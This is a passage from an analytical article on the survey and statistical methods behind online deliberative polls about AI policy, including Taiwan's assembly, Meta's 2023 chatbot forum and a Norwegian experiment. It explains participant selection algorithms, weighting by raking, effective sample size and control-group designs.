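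Taiwan's figures are harder to explain. If 447 people had spent the full two hours in their rooms, the platform would have recorded 894 hours. It recorded 582, or 1.2 hours for each person assigned to a room. Either many people arrived late and left early, or fewer than 447 fully attended both sessions.

### Who turns up, and why

The ministry reports that 53.6% of the people who completed Taiwan's assembly had a college degree and another 34.7% a graduate degree, leaving 11.7% with less education. The organizers had planned for about half the participants to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with a national survey of employees, but 404 of the 436, or 92.7%, did. The 104 digital professionals do not account for this high share, because at least 300 of the other 332 participants, or 90%, also needed a computer or the internet at work. The organizers selected people from the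 outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but none of them took part.

The Indian part of the 2025 wearables forum was unbalanced in other ways. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 62% of the participants were men, 62% were under 35 and 63% lived in urban areas, although most Indians live in the countryside. Only 2.3% were 65 or older. The participants deliberated in Hindi, which excluded Indians who don't speak it. The lab reports that 49% of the participants in the American part were men and 23% were 65 or older.

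These figures describe the people who came but don't explain why others stayed away. In *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone write that who accepts such invitations is an open area of research. They count 1,541 participants in the 2023 forum and compare those recruited in different waves of invitations. People who agreed only after several reminders almost didn't take part, so if they differ from those who agreed at once, people who never agreed may differ even more. The study also examines whether late recruits speak, interrupt and vote differently in the discussions. Its published abstract doesn't give the answers to these questions. The abstract of Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*, a second study of the forum, reports the size of the two groups but no findings about who attended.

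Attitudes to AI may affect who takes part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, telling some that AI would handle tasks in a deliberation and others that humans would. People were less willing to join when AI was involved, especially if they saw AI as risky. The Stanford platform replaces the human moderator with software, and the events it hosts for Meta and Taiwan are about technology. If invitees know this, the people most worried about AI may be the most likely to decline, and their absence would bias the opinions the surveys measure. However, the experiment measured stated willingness, which can be far from actual attendance, as the Brazilian figures show.

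Gelauff and colleagues point out that meeting online helps people who cannot travel, such as caregivers, but is harder for people with little technical skill or no quiet room. Joining online also takes so little commitment that attendance is hard to predict. This is partly why the developers replaced an earlier system in which organizers assigned people to rooms in advance. Meta says it helps participants with technology, internet access and childcare when they need it.

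Goyal and colleagues write that participants in the forums they studied, including Meta's in 2022 and 2023, received "reasonable monetary compensation", but don't give the amount. The ministry's account of recruitment in Taiwan does not mention payment. For comparison, participants in an online deliberation on population policy, also recruited through a survey panel, received 50 Singapore dollars (US$37), according to *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019).

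Payment can reduce non-response bias by giving people who find the topic dull a reason to come. It can also attract people who need the money more, so its effect on the sample depends on who would have come without it. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) examines members' motives in an Austrian citizens' assembly that paid unusually well. Women and gender-diverse respondents gave more weight than men to contributing their own ideas, honoring their selection and having new experiences. Haselmayer cautions that the assembly was an unusual case and that public authorities would struggle to justify paying as much.

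## Stratifying the selection and weighting the sample

Organizers can correct for an unbalanced group of volunteers before the event, by choosing participants so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and sex, or afterward, by giving some participants' answers more weight than others'. Taiwan's organizers did both. Meta's 2023 forum relied mainly on weighting, because its organizers invited every interested panelist they had not assigned to the control group.

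### From strata to quotas

Suppose 400 people volunteer for 40 seats, and the organizer wants the participants to match the adult population by age and education. Stratified random selection would divide the seats among four groups as follows.

| Group | Share of adults | Seats | Volunteers | Chance of a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 30% | 12 | 160 | 7.5% |
| Under 50, no degree | 20% | 8 | 40 | 20% |
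| 50 or over, degree | 20% | 8 | 160 | 5% |
| 50 or over, no degree | 30% | 12 | 40 | 30% |

A plain lottery among these volunteers would give graduates about 32 of the 40 seats. Stratification gives them 20, which matches their share of the population, but an older volunteer without a degree is then six times as likely to be selected as an older graduate. Graduates are often overrepresented in real groups of volunteers too. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) note in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that college graduates are more likely than other people to accept an invitation.

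The method becomes impractical as the organizer adds traits. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education and six regions make 144 groups, so with 40 seats most groups would be entitled to less than one seat. Organizers therefore often set a separate quota for each trait, usually as a range. A 40-person panel might need 19 to 21 women, whatever their ages. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026).

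Quotas for different traits can conflict. Suppose a panel of four needs two women, two people under 40 and two people without a degree, and every volunteer is either a woman over 40 with a degree, a man under 40 with a degree, or a man over 40 without one. Each volunteer counts toward only one quota, so the organizer can meet any two quotas but would need six people to meet all three. Conflicts like this are hard to spot among hundreds of volunteers. Even with only three traits, deciding whether an acceptable panel exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

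Meeting every quota doesn't guarantee the right combinations of traits. A panel can include enough women and enough young people but hardly any young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out.

### How selection algorithms equalize chances

Older selection programs filled the seats one at a time, picking at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. They usually found an acceptable panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, which they call LEGACY, on data from ten real panels. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Their average chance was 6.4%, but the person least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%.

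The volunteers with the lowest chances of selection had many traits that were too common among the volunteers. People with these traits are also more likely to volunteer, but not by enough to offset their low chances. In the typical case, the least favored volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To offset that, the volunteer would have to be more than 100 times as likely as the average person to accept an invitation, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of people accept, as is usual.

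The replacement that Flanigan and colleagues developed, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. Suppose a panel of two must contain one man and one woman, one with a degree and one without. The volunteers are three women with degrees, one woman without, one man with a degree and one man without. Only four panels are possible. The man without a degree can serve with any of the three women who have one, or the man with a degree can serve with the woman without one.

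The quotas make it impossible to give everyone an equal one-in-three chance, because the man without a degree has to serve whenever any of the three women with degrees does. LEXIMIN gives each of the four possible panels a 25% probability, so the man without a degree has a 75% chance of serving and the other five volunteers each have a 25% chance. If the organizer instead drew one person at random and then found a suitable partner, each woman with a degree would have only a 22% chance.

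In practice there are too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few acceptable ones and calculates the probabilities of drawing each one that make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. It then searches for another panel that would make those chances more equal, adds it and recalculates. When no other panel would help, it draws one at random using the final probabilities. For the 1,727 volunteers, this took 67 minutes on a laptop and raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03% to 2.6%.

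The draw can also be public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to pick the three digits. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on.

#### Other ideas of a fair draw

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes another way to make a draw more equal, called Minimax, which makes the highest chance as low as possible instead of raising the lowest. In the six-person example, Minimax would reduce the chance of the man without a degree from 75% to 50%, but it would also reduce the chance of each of the three women with degrees from 25% to about 17%.

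The choice also affects how much people can gain by lying. Under LEXIMIN, the man with a degree could double his chance of selection from 25% to 50% by claiming not to have one. The woman without a degree would then have no possible partner, and so no chance of selection. Under Minimax, his chance would be 50% whether he lied or not.

LEXIMIN also spreads its probabilities over relatively few panels, so two volunteers can each have a fair chance of selection and yet almost always serve together, or never. De Azevedo and Gölz propose an algorithm, MAXENTROPY, that gives every acceptable panel the same probability. In principle, an organizer could get the same result by drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw met them all. MAXENTROPY is fast enough to handle 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried. It makes individual chances less equal than LEXIMIN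 does, but more equal than LEGACY does.

De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often the selected panels still met those quotas. Their algorithms' panels did so more often than those chosen by LEXIMIN and related algorithms. This helps when organizers overlook an important trait, but no algorithm can select people who never volunteered.

Neither Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs nor Chang and colleagues mention a selection algorithm of this kind, and it isn't clear that either event needed one. Meta's organizers had no quotas to fill at this stage. The Taiwanese ministry reports three age bands and five regions, which make 30 groups when combined with two sexes. With at least 400 seats, the groups would average at least 13 people each, enough for ordinary stratified selection.

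### Taiwan's targets and the people who came

Besides matching the population by sex, age and place of residence, Taiwan's organizers aimed for 53.6% of participants to need a computer or the internet at work. The table compares the 436 people who completed the assembly with that target and with the Taipei City Government's population figures for the end of 2023. The regional shares come from adding up its county totals, which cover all ages and exclude the islands of Kinmen and Matsu.

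| Trait | Population or target | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.7% | 48.8% |
| Northern region | 46.1% | 47.5% |
| Central region | 24.7% | 23.8% |
| Southern region | 26.9% | 26.3% |
| Eastern region | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Need a computer or the internet at work | 53.6% (target) | 92.7% |
| College degree or more | 49.7% | 88.3% |

The match on sex and region is close. The sample included no one from Kinmen or Matsu, so the assembly had no opinions from those islands. This matters little for national results, because the islands have less than 1% of the population and a proportional sample of 436 would include about three islanders.

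Among people who completed the assembly, the share who needed a computer at work was 39 percentage points above the 53.6% target. If the people offered places had matched the target, those who needed a computer at work would have had to be about 11 times as likely as the others to complete the assembly. More likely, the organizers relaxed the target, which was provisional, because too few people without such jobs volunteered.

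The target was also wrong for a sample of adults, because it describes only employees. About 57% of people aged 15 and over had jobs in 2023, according to the Taipei City Government's figures. If 53.6% of those workers needed a computer or the internet at work, that is only about 31% of everyone in that age range. The true gap may therefore be about 60 points.

But some participants may have understood the question loosely. People aged 60 and over made up 29.4% of participants, and only 7.3% of all participants said they did not need a computer or the internet. At least three-quarters of the older participants must therefore have said they needed one for work, at an age when many people have retired.

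The education gap is clearer. The population figure of 49.7% covers everyone aged 15 and over, so the share among adults is probably slightly higher, but still far below 88.3%. People with graduate degrees were even more over-represented. They made up 34.7% of participants, compared with about 9% of people aged 15 and over at the end of 2025, according to interior ministry data in the Taipei Times (2026).

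Tang has said that the participants had "the same demographic breakdown by gender, education, place of residence, occupation, and so on". The ministry's figures support this for gender and residence but contradict it for education. Answers to the computer question suggest that occupation did not match either, and the ministry does not list occupation among the traits it used to match the population. Tang has also called the group "statistically the same as the wider polity", a broader claim with the same problem.

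An education quota could have reduced the gap if enough people without degrees had volunteered. Filling half of the 436 seats would have taken about 218 of them. The ministry does not report the education of all 1,760 respondents, but if the share without degrees was similar to that among participants, only about 206 respondents had no degree, and some of them would not have attended. The organizers could have held a smaller assembly, or sent more invitations and reserved places for people without degrees. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) mentions research on how to replace people who drop out of an assembly, which would help when one group is less likely to attend.

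### How raking works

After the event, researchers can still adjust the results by weighting. If they know the population share of every combination of traits, they can divide each share by the corresponding share of the sample to get a weight. Often they know only the totals for each trait, or some combinations contain too few people. They can then use raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, which needs only the totals.

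Suppose that a sample of 100 people contains 60 men and 40 women, and that 70 of the 100 have degrees. In the population, half of adults are women and half have degrees. Raking proceeds as follows:

1. Correct for sex. Multiply each man's weight by 50/60 and each woman's by 50/40. The sexes now balance, but graduates still make up 68.75% of the weighted sample.
2. Correct for education. Multiply each graduate's weight by 50/68.75 and everyone else's by 50/31.25. Education now balances, but men have slipped to 47.3%.
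3. Correct for sex again, then education again, and repeat until both match.

| Group | People | After step 1 | After step 2 | Final | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, degree | 45 | 37.5 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 0.64 |
| Men, no degree | 15 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 1.42 |
| Women, degree | 25 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 0.85 |
| Women, no degree | 15 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 28.7 | 1.91 |

Each correction disturbs the previous one by a smaller amount, and two rounds are nearly enough here. In the final weights, a woman without a degree counts three times as much as a man with one.

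The totals for sex and education now match the population, but the combinations may not. In this sample, men are more likely than women to have degrees, and they still are after raking. If the reverse is true in the population, the weighted sample will have too few women with degrees, even though it has the right number of women and graduates overall.

#### What Taiwan's weights corrected

Taiwan's organizers weighted the sample by raking on sex, age and region. Nobody from Kinmen and Matsu took part, so the organizers planned to divide the islands' share among the other four regions if their absence made a significant difference. They then used chi-square tests to check that the weighted sample did not differ significantly from the population on these variables.

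These tests were almost certain to pass, because raking makes the sample match the population on those traits. They could not detect the education gap. The weights probably changed the results very little, since the participants already matched the population closely by sex and region. A northerner's answers, for instance, needed a weight of about 0.97.

Failing to correct for education matters if people with and without degrees disagree. Suppose that 80% of graduates support a proposal, compared with 60% of everyone else. Support would then be 77.7% in the assembly, compared with 69.9% in the population. In general, the error is about 39% of the difference in support between the two groups.

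### The weights in Meta's 2023 forum

YouGov weighted the participants and the control group separately in each country. In all four countries, it raked on education and on age and gender combined, so the sample should have the right number of young women, for example, and not only the right numbers of women and of young people.

In the United States, YouGov also corrected for race, and it took several steps before raking:

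1. It combined the participants with its file of people from the American Community Survey, and used age, gender, race, years of education and region to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the file.
2. It sorted people into ten bands by this estimate and weighted the participants so that each band had its proper share.
3. It weighted them again to match combinations of gender, age, race and education.

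With two genders and four categories for each of the other traits, step 3 involves at least 128 combinations. The 393 American participants average about three per combination, so some combinations were probably empty. The final raking ensured that at least the totals matched.

Chang and colleagues give two sets of figures for the participants, apparently before and after weighting.

| Country | Over 54, before | Over 54, after | Some university or more, before | Some university or more, after |
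|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 19.0% | 19.2% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Germany | 52.0% | 51.3% | No data | No data |
| Spain | 32.6% | 31.7% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| United States | 37.7% | 37.3% | 68.5% | 62.3% |

The weighted Spanish figure for university education is what remains after subtracting the other three categories, because the report prints it as 5880.0%.

More than half of the German participants were over 54, and their average age was 51.6, compared with 38.7 in Brazil. Weighting hardly changed the age shares in any country, but it had more effect on education, where the American and Spanish samples had too many people with university experience.

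Germany is harder to judge because the organizers had no data on education after secondary school. They knew that 65.5% of participants had the Abitur, the school-leaving certificate that qualifies Germans for university, but not how many had gone on to university.

The largest correction was in Brazil, where weighting raised the share of participants with no more than primary education from 7.7% to 21.7%. Only 26 people were in this group, so each counted as nearly three. Weighting still left participants and the control group different in education, since the same category made up 13.2% of the Brazilian control group. The two shares should be equal if YouGov raked both groups to the same education totals, but it may have used broader categories than those in Chang and colleagues' tables, or limited the largest weights.

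#### How much education affected opinions

The forum gives some idea of how much an education gap can distort results, though its least educated groups were too small to support any conclusion about such people. In Spain, the roughly four people with no more than primary education were 30 to 40 percentage points less likely than others to agree that chatbots should favor predictable answers. In the United States, the corresponding group of about 11 was about 20 points less favorable to humanlike chatbots.

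Among people with at least secondary education, opinions differed little in either country. Most Taiwanese adults without degrees have finished high school, so the error from Taiwan's education gap may also be small. But the comparison is weak because the Taiwanese participants answered different questions, and the people without degrees who joined either event may not have been typical.

### What correcting Taiwan's education gap would cost

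Unequal weights make a result less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

This is roughly the number of equally weighted respondents who would give a result of the same precision. Two people with weights of 1 and 1 count as two respondents. With weights of 3 and 1, they count as 16 ÷ 10, or 1.6.

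In Taiwan, 50.3% of people aged 15 and over had no college degree, but only 11.7% of the participants, or 51 people, were in that position. Each would need a weight of 50.3 ÷ 11.7, or about 4.3. The 385 participants with degrees would each need a weight of 49.7 ÷ 88.3, or about 0.56. The effective sample size would be:

436² ÷ (51 × 4.30² + 385 × 0.563²) ≈ 178

Correcting for education would therefore reduce Taiwan's effective sample size from 436 to 178. For a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error would grow from 4.7 to 7.3 percentage points. The official figure for the share of people with degrees includes teenagers. If the share among adults is 53%, the effective sample size would be about 198. Weighting to the ministry's target for computer use instead would reduce it to about 134.

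The same calculation for Meta's forum shows that weighting shrinks the effective sample less when the sample starts closer to the population. In Brazil, weighting for education alone would reduce 336 participants to an effective sample of 264. In the United States, it would reduce 393 to about 385. Weighting for age, gender and race as well would lower both numbers further.

Whether Taiwan should have accepted this loss of precision depends on how much opinions differ by education. If they differ by 20 points, leaving education uncorrected produces an error of 7.7 points, which is much larger than the loss of precision. If they differ by two points, the error is less than one point, and weighting adds more error than it removes. Weighting reduces the total error once the difference exceeds about seven points. The organizers had everyone's answers and education levels, so they could have calculated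 the difference for each question and published the results with and without education weighting.

These figures hold only if the participants at each education level are a random sample of people at that level. If they are not, the real uncertainty is larger than the margin of error, and weighting would magnify anything unusual about the 51 participants without degrees, because they would account for half of the national result.

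### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting corrects the size of each group in the sample but doesn't change the opinions within it. Suppose 70% of Taiwanese graduates think AI is good for them, compared with 40% of people without degrees. The graduates who join an assembly are typical, but the people without degrees who join are unusually interested in technology, and 70% of them also think AI is good for them. The assembly's result would be 70% with or without weights, while the population figure would be about 55%.

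Besides being more interested in the subject, people who volunteer may be more confident about speaking to strangers, or more trusting of whoever invited them, than others of the same age, sex and education. In Taiwan, 59% of participants expressed trust in the Ministry of Digital Affairs before the deliberation began. The weighting does not show whether this share is higher than among people who ignored the ministry's text message.

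Experience with chatbots raises the same problem for Meta's forum, where about 60% of participants had used one. In the United States, users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to agree that people should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships. If only 40% of American adults had used a chatbot at the time, a 25-point difference between users and non-users would have made the forum overstate the public's initial support by about five points, unless weighting by age, gender, education and race corrected part of the error.

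An organizer who suspects such a difference can also rake on chatbot use or trust in government, or set quotas for them when selecting participants. Either method requires a reliable population figure from a survey without the same bias.

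## Setting up a control group

A control group helps show whether deliberation changed participants' minds, which weighting a sample to resemble the public can't do. In Meta's 2023 forum, Brazilian participants became more favorable to chatbots that respond to a user's emotional cues, as long as the user knows about it. Their average rating rose from 6.69 to 7.16 on a 0-to-10 scale, a statistically significant change. But Chang and colleagues also report that the average in the Brazilian control group, which didn't deliberate, rose from 6.57 to 7.06. Without the control group, the organizers could easily have credited the deliberation with a change that happened anyway.

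### What else changes between two surveys

News can change participants' opinions between the first and second surveys. The 2023 forum took place on October 28 and 29. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and on November 1 Britain opened an international summit on AI safety. Participants who answered the second survey that week may have been reacting to these events as well as to the discussions.

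Taking the first survey can also change how people answer the second. A person who has never wondered whether a chatbot should cite only peer-reviewed research may guess at an answer, think about it afterward and answer differently the next time. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. In Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, Goyal and colleagues found that opinions in the control groups consistently moved closer together between the two surveys, even though the organizers had given these groups no briefing materials. Without a control group, an analyst might have attributed the same convergence among participants to their discussions.

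Average ratings also changed in the 2023 control groups. Chang and colleagues' tables cover 36 proposals in each of four countries, which gives 144 averages, and 13 of these changed significantly. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about seven significant changes.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice. Survey answers vary from day to day for no particular reason, so someone whose usual answer is 7 may answer 9 once and will probably give a lower number the next time. People with extreme first answers tend to give more moderate second answers even if nothing has influenced them. If an organizer reports that the strongest opponents of a proposal softened, they need to know how much the strongest opponents in the control group softened too. Goyal and colleagues made this comparison and found that participants moved toward the average only marginally more than controls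 did.

When people drop out, the average can shift even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose that 50 people rate a proposal 8 and another 50 rate it 4, for an average of 6. If 20 of the people who rated it 4 leave before the second survey, the average rises to 6.5. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same people before and after, but their results describe only the people who finished.

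### Subtracting the control group's change

If a control group experiences the same news and answers the same surveys, its change estimates what would have happened to the participants without the deliberation. The difference-in-differences method subtracts it:

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One of the 2023 proposals would let chatbots use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling that person. The Brazilian ratings were as follows.

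| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (336) | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.058 |
| Controls (362) | 5.75 | 5.85 | +0.09 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −1.148 |

The control group's change is 0.09 rather than 0.10 because Chang and colleagues rounded the averages. Comparing only the second surveys would have given a difference of −1.83, but participants were already 0.67 points lower than the control group before the forum began. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change removes that initial gap.

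The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe what the Brazilian participants would have thought if they had stayed at home. If their average would have fallen by 0.3 points anyway, the forum's true effect was about −0.76 rather than −1.148.

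Random assignment is the best reason to believe the assumption. When people are randomly assigned to deliberate or not, the two groups should differ only by chance and should respond alike to later events. This holds only if the groups are still comparable when they take the second survey.

### How Meta formed its control groups

The organizers drew both the invited group and the control group from YouGov panelists who had expressed interest in the forum. Chang and colleagues write only that they "assigned" people to each group, while Goyal and colleagues specify that the assignment was random. The control groups were smaller than the invited groups, which is not a problem as long as the assignment was random.

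| Country | Invited to the forum | Control group | Share of invited people who completed | Share of controls who completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1,061 | 472 | 31.7% | 76.7% |
| Germany | 1,005 | 291 | 40.0% | 81.1% |
| Spain | 940 | 350 | 44.0% | 77.7% |
| United States | 968 | 389 | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| Total | 3,974 | 1,502 | 38.9% | 73.8% |

Drawing the control group from interested panelists was a good choice, because a group of ordinary YouGov panelists would have included many people who didn't want to discuss chatbots. Any difference in how the two groups changed might then have reflected their different levels of interest.

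The second survey weakens the design because the organizers sent it to everyone in the control group, but only to those invited people who had attended the forum. The published comparison is therefore between the 38.9% of the invited group who spent part of a weekend at the forum and the 73.8% of the control group who filled in the survey. Because people chose whether to attend, the random invitations do not ensure that these two groups are comparable.

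A hypothetical case shows how this could produce a false effect. Suppose that Brazilians who would attend such a forum also follow news about AI, and that the news that month lowered their support for a proposal by 0.3 points, while everyone else's support stayed the same. The participants' average would fall by 0.3. If all such people in the control group completed the second survey, they would make up about 41% of the controls in the results, and the control average would fall by only 0.12. The difference-in-differences would then be −0.18, even though the forum had no effect on anyone's support.

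The control groups account well for news and panel conditioning that affect everyone alike, but not for differences between people who attend and people who don't. Stanford CDDRL, the center on democracy that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, therefore made too strong a claim when it stated in its announcement *Navigating the Future of AI* that the small groups and the control groups "ensured" that the outcomes accurately reflected the effects of deliberation.

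### Intention-to-treat analysis

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients in a trial stop taking their pills. Their usual answer is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control group, including the people who never took the treatment. For a deliberation, the calculation would be:

(average change among everyone invited) − (average change among all controls)

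Comparing everyone invited with the controls preserves the random assignment, because people's later choices can't move them between groups. This comparison measures the effect of being invited, which is smaller than the effect of attending. If the Brazilian absentees had changed exactly as the controls did, an effect of −1.148 among the 31.7% who attended would average about −0.36 across everyone invited.

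Researchers can then calculate the effect on those who attended by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the turnout rate, provided that an unused invitation has no effect on opinions and nobody in the control group gets into the forum. In this example, −0.36 divided by 0.317 is roughly −1.15. Unlike the published figure, this estimate doesn't depend on attendees and absentees being similar.

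Nobody can do this for the 2023 forum, because the organizers have no second survey from the 2,429 people who were invited but don't appear in the results. Emailing them the survey would have cost little compared with running the forum, and their answers would also have shown whether absentees changed in the same way as the controls. Some would have ignored the survey, as a quarter of the controls did, but the two groups would have been much more comparable.

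The safer method is also less precise. Suppose that individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of three points, which is roughly consistent with the size of the differences that Chang and colleagues found significant. In Brazil, the published type of comparison would then have a margin of error of about 0.45 points. An estimate of the effect on attendees from an intention-to-treat analysis would have a margin of about one point, even if all 1,533 people had answered. An effect of −1.148 would be only just large enough to distinguish from zero. Organizers who want both safety and precision need a higher turnout, which they could get by asking people to commit to specific dates before dividing them into groups.

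Researchers could partly correct this problem without new data. They could use the invited group to work out which baseline characteristics predict attendance, then give more weight to controls with those characteristics, so that the control group resembles the attendees more closely. But this can correct only for traits that the baseline survey measured, and it may not have measured how much people wanted to discuss AI with strangers.

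### Checking the groups against each other

Chang and colleagues compared the participants' first-survey ratings with the controls'. Out of 36 proposals, the two groups differed significantly on 13 in Germany, three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. If the groups were comparable, chance would produce about two significant differences in each country. Answers to similar proposals tend to be correlated, so a chance difference between the groups can affect several of them, but 13 is still hard to attribute to chance.

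The groups looked better matched on demographics, apart from the education gap in Brazil. In Germany, 19.2% of the control group were aged 25 to 34, compared with 13.3% of participants, but the difference was not significant. Chang and colleagues report a 14.4-point gap in university education between the Spanish groups, but this seems to be a misprint, since the other rows of their table imply a gap of about three points.

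In Germany, participants were more opposed than controls to chatbots that act without people's knowledge and to unrestricted use of chatbots for romance. They were also more favorable to sources such as the World Health Organization and peer-reviewed research. These differences look more like the result of a more cautious group turning up for the weekend than like random noise. It is unclear why this happened in Germany and not in Spain, where turnout was higher.

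Counting significant differences can also understate how much the groups differed. The American groups differed by more than half a point on five proposals, but none of those differences was significant, while a German gap of 0.35 was. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.36 points in Germany, 0.26 in the United States, 0.24 in Brazil and 0.18 in Spain. By this measure, the American groups were no better matched than the Brazilian ones.

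#### Whether the gaps were small enough to ignore

Chang and colleagues reply that the differences were small on a 0-to-10 scale and that both groups were on the same side of the midpoint. The second claim is true of all 13 German proposals, although on one the controls were practically neutral (4.98) while the participants were opposed (4.04). But the claim is irrelevant, because two groups can both oppose a proposal and still respond differently to the same news.

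In Germany, the gaps between the groups before the forum were slightly larger than the forum's apparent effect. The average difference-in-differences, ignoring direction, was about 0.30 points.

Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on proposals where the groups already differed significantly. In the table below, each gap is the participants' average minus the controls'.

| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after | Measured effect |
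|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should offer friendship only, not romance | +0.64 | +0.21 | −0.43 |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | −1.06 | −0.45 | +0.60 |
| People may use AI in their relationships without telling the other person | −0.72 | −0.27 | +0.45 |
| Chatbots should present tradeoffs from the country that created them | −0.35 | +0.16 | +0.51 |
| Chatbots should rely mainly on the user's national organizations | −0.70 | +0.31 | +1.01 |

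In every case, the effect runs in the opposite direction to the initial gap, and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Part of any initial gap comes from how people happened to answer that day, and that part tends to disappear in the second survey. A difference-in-differences estimate then includes this shrinkage in the effect of deliberation.

The third row is the hardest to interpret. Participants' support for secretly using AI in relationships fell by 0.12 points, which was not significant, while the controls' support fell by 0.57. Subtracting the controls' change gives a positive effect of 0.45, which would mean the forum made people more favorable to a proposal that they liked slightly less afterward. This is possible if something in the news turned Germans against secret AI help and the deliberation protected participants from that influence. It is at least as likely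 that the controls' first average was unusually high.

Regression to the mean can't explain everything in the table, because it can close a gap but not reverse it, and in the last two rows the participants ended up above the controls. But on the proposal with the largest effect, participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80 while controls, who did not deliberate, fell from 6.02 to 5.49, so more than half of the effect came from the controls.

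Researchers can reduce the problem by using each person's first answer to predict the second, instead of subtracting the whole initial gap. Suppose a one-point difference in the first survey predicts only a half-point difference in the second. Half of the initial gap of −0.70 would then have disappeared even without the forum, leaving −0.35. The gap after the forum was +0.31, so the estimated effect would be 0.66 instead of 1.01.

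The same correction would strengthen the Brazilian result on past conversations. Participants there started below the controls and moved further away from them, whereas regression to the mean would have brought the groups closer together. The initial gap is a reason to be wary of the German effects in particular, but not to dismiss the forum's results as a whole.

For Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes the participants and controls as balanced on demographics and attitudes toward AI. But groups with similar general attitudes can still differ on particular proposals, as the German figures suggest.

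### Norway's comparison group also deliberated

A Norwegian experiment avoided much of the attendance problem by giving both groups something to attend. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a Deliberative Poll on three possible government uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, choosing which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and deciding whom to release on parole.

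The organizers drew 24,001 people at random from the population, and 207 (0.86%) took part. According to Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI*, one group discussed AI while the other discussed carbon capture and storage. Participants received briefing materials on their group's topic, then spent five hours on the Stanford platform discussing proposals and questioning experts. The events took place in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

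Both groups therefore consisted of people willing to spend five hours in an online deliberation. They also talked to strangers, used the same software and answered the same questions about AI twice. If these experiences alone make people more agreeable or more thoughtful, the carbon group should show the same change. The groups differed only in the material about AI. People might still have dropped out when they learned their topic, but this is a much smaller difference than the one between a weekend forum and a questionnaire.

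Support for AI rose in the group that discussed it and hardly changed in the carbon group. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for using AI in parole decisions went from 3.58 to 4.49 in the AI group and from 3.49 to 3.42 in the carbon group, a difference-in-differences of 0.97. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives estimates of between 0.85 and 1.00 points for the three uses of AI. Its regression table seems to have the refugee and parole labels swapped, which doesn't affect the range.

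These effects are large. The smallest is about 14% of the scale's length, compared with about 11% for the largest in Meta's 2023 forum, the Brazilian one above. This may be because few Norwegians had firm opinions in 2022 about algorithms for settling refugees. The estimates are also imprecise because the sample was small. The three standard errors are roughly 0.25 to 0.32, so the true effects could plausibly be half a point larger or smaller.

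The groups were fairly well matched. The 118 people in the AI group began with slightly more self-reported knowledge of AI than the 89 in the carbon group. This was the only significant difference among 18 terms in the balance test, which is about what chance would produce. The participants were less representative of Norway. Population records show that 61% of them had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted for age, gender and county, but those weights did not include education.

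Arnesen and colleagues call the result experimental evidence for earlier findings that link knowledge of AI to support for it. Self-reported knowledge of AI rose by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale in the AI group and by 0.01 in the carbon group. However, the experiment tested the effect of a whole day about AI, not of knowledge alone. Participants may have become more favorable to AI because they learned how the systems work, because the experts seemed trustworthy, or because others in their group were enthusiastic.

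### The American deliberation of October 2025

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab made two separate comparisons in its deliberation on Colorado's consumer AI law: 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. The participants considered AI systems that make predictions or decisions about people, rather than chatbots. The topics included AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop and use such systems.

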